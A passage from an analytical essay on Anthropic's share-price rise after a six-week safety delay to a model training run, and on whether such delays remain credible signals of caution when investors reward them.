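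- On Monday, November 30, they closed at $106.45.
- On December 3, they reached $123.18 amid news about cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

Subtracting the Nasdaq's rise on each day leaves a gain of 14.4 percentage points on the Monday and 8.7 on the Friday before. The Monday gain was unusual, but not so unusual that it needs its own explanation. More than half of it came after the market opened, when investors already knew about the delay.

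정 mentions the view that the safety measures increased trust in the company, but also points to investors looking for a bargain after the previous week's fall. Technology shares rose generally that day, and Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Investors may have taken that as proof of its models' capabilities. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, adds that sales by insiders and the end of restrictions on selling could still move the price.

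Even the part of the rise that the delay caused could have several explanations. Investors may have expected customers and officials to trust Anthropic more, or thought that a theft or an accident had become less likely. They may have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks. They may also have concluded that a company willing to wait must be comfortably ahead, in which case the delay signalled strength and only incidentally caution.

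None of this shows that the delay was free. If it reduced Anthropic's value by $20 billion while other news added $210 billion, the shares would still have risen as much as they did. Shareholders care mainly about profit, so their reaction is also weak evidence of how much the delay protected anyone else.

A reward that developers expect in advance makes a delay less informative. Suppose investors add $50 million to the value of any developer they believe is careful, on top of the $60 million that the regulator's trust was worth in the original example. The careless developer will then copy delays of up to 11 weeks instead of 6. The careful developer can still stand out by waiting 11 weeks. But if investors paid $10 million for each week of delay, whatever they believed about the developer, waiting would cost the careless developer nothing, and no delay could distinguish the two.

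Amodei could not have counted on a 16 percent rise when he decided to postpone the run, and he might reasonably have feared a fall. The rise therefore does little to weaken his decision as a signal of caution. It matters more for the next company that announces a delay, because its executives will have seen Anthropic's shares go up. OpenAI has been preparing its own stock market listing, which Nolan reported in September had slipped toward 2027. If it announces a long safety delay shortly before selling shares, investors will have more reason than they had in November to ask whether the announcement was meant to influence them.
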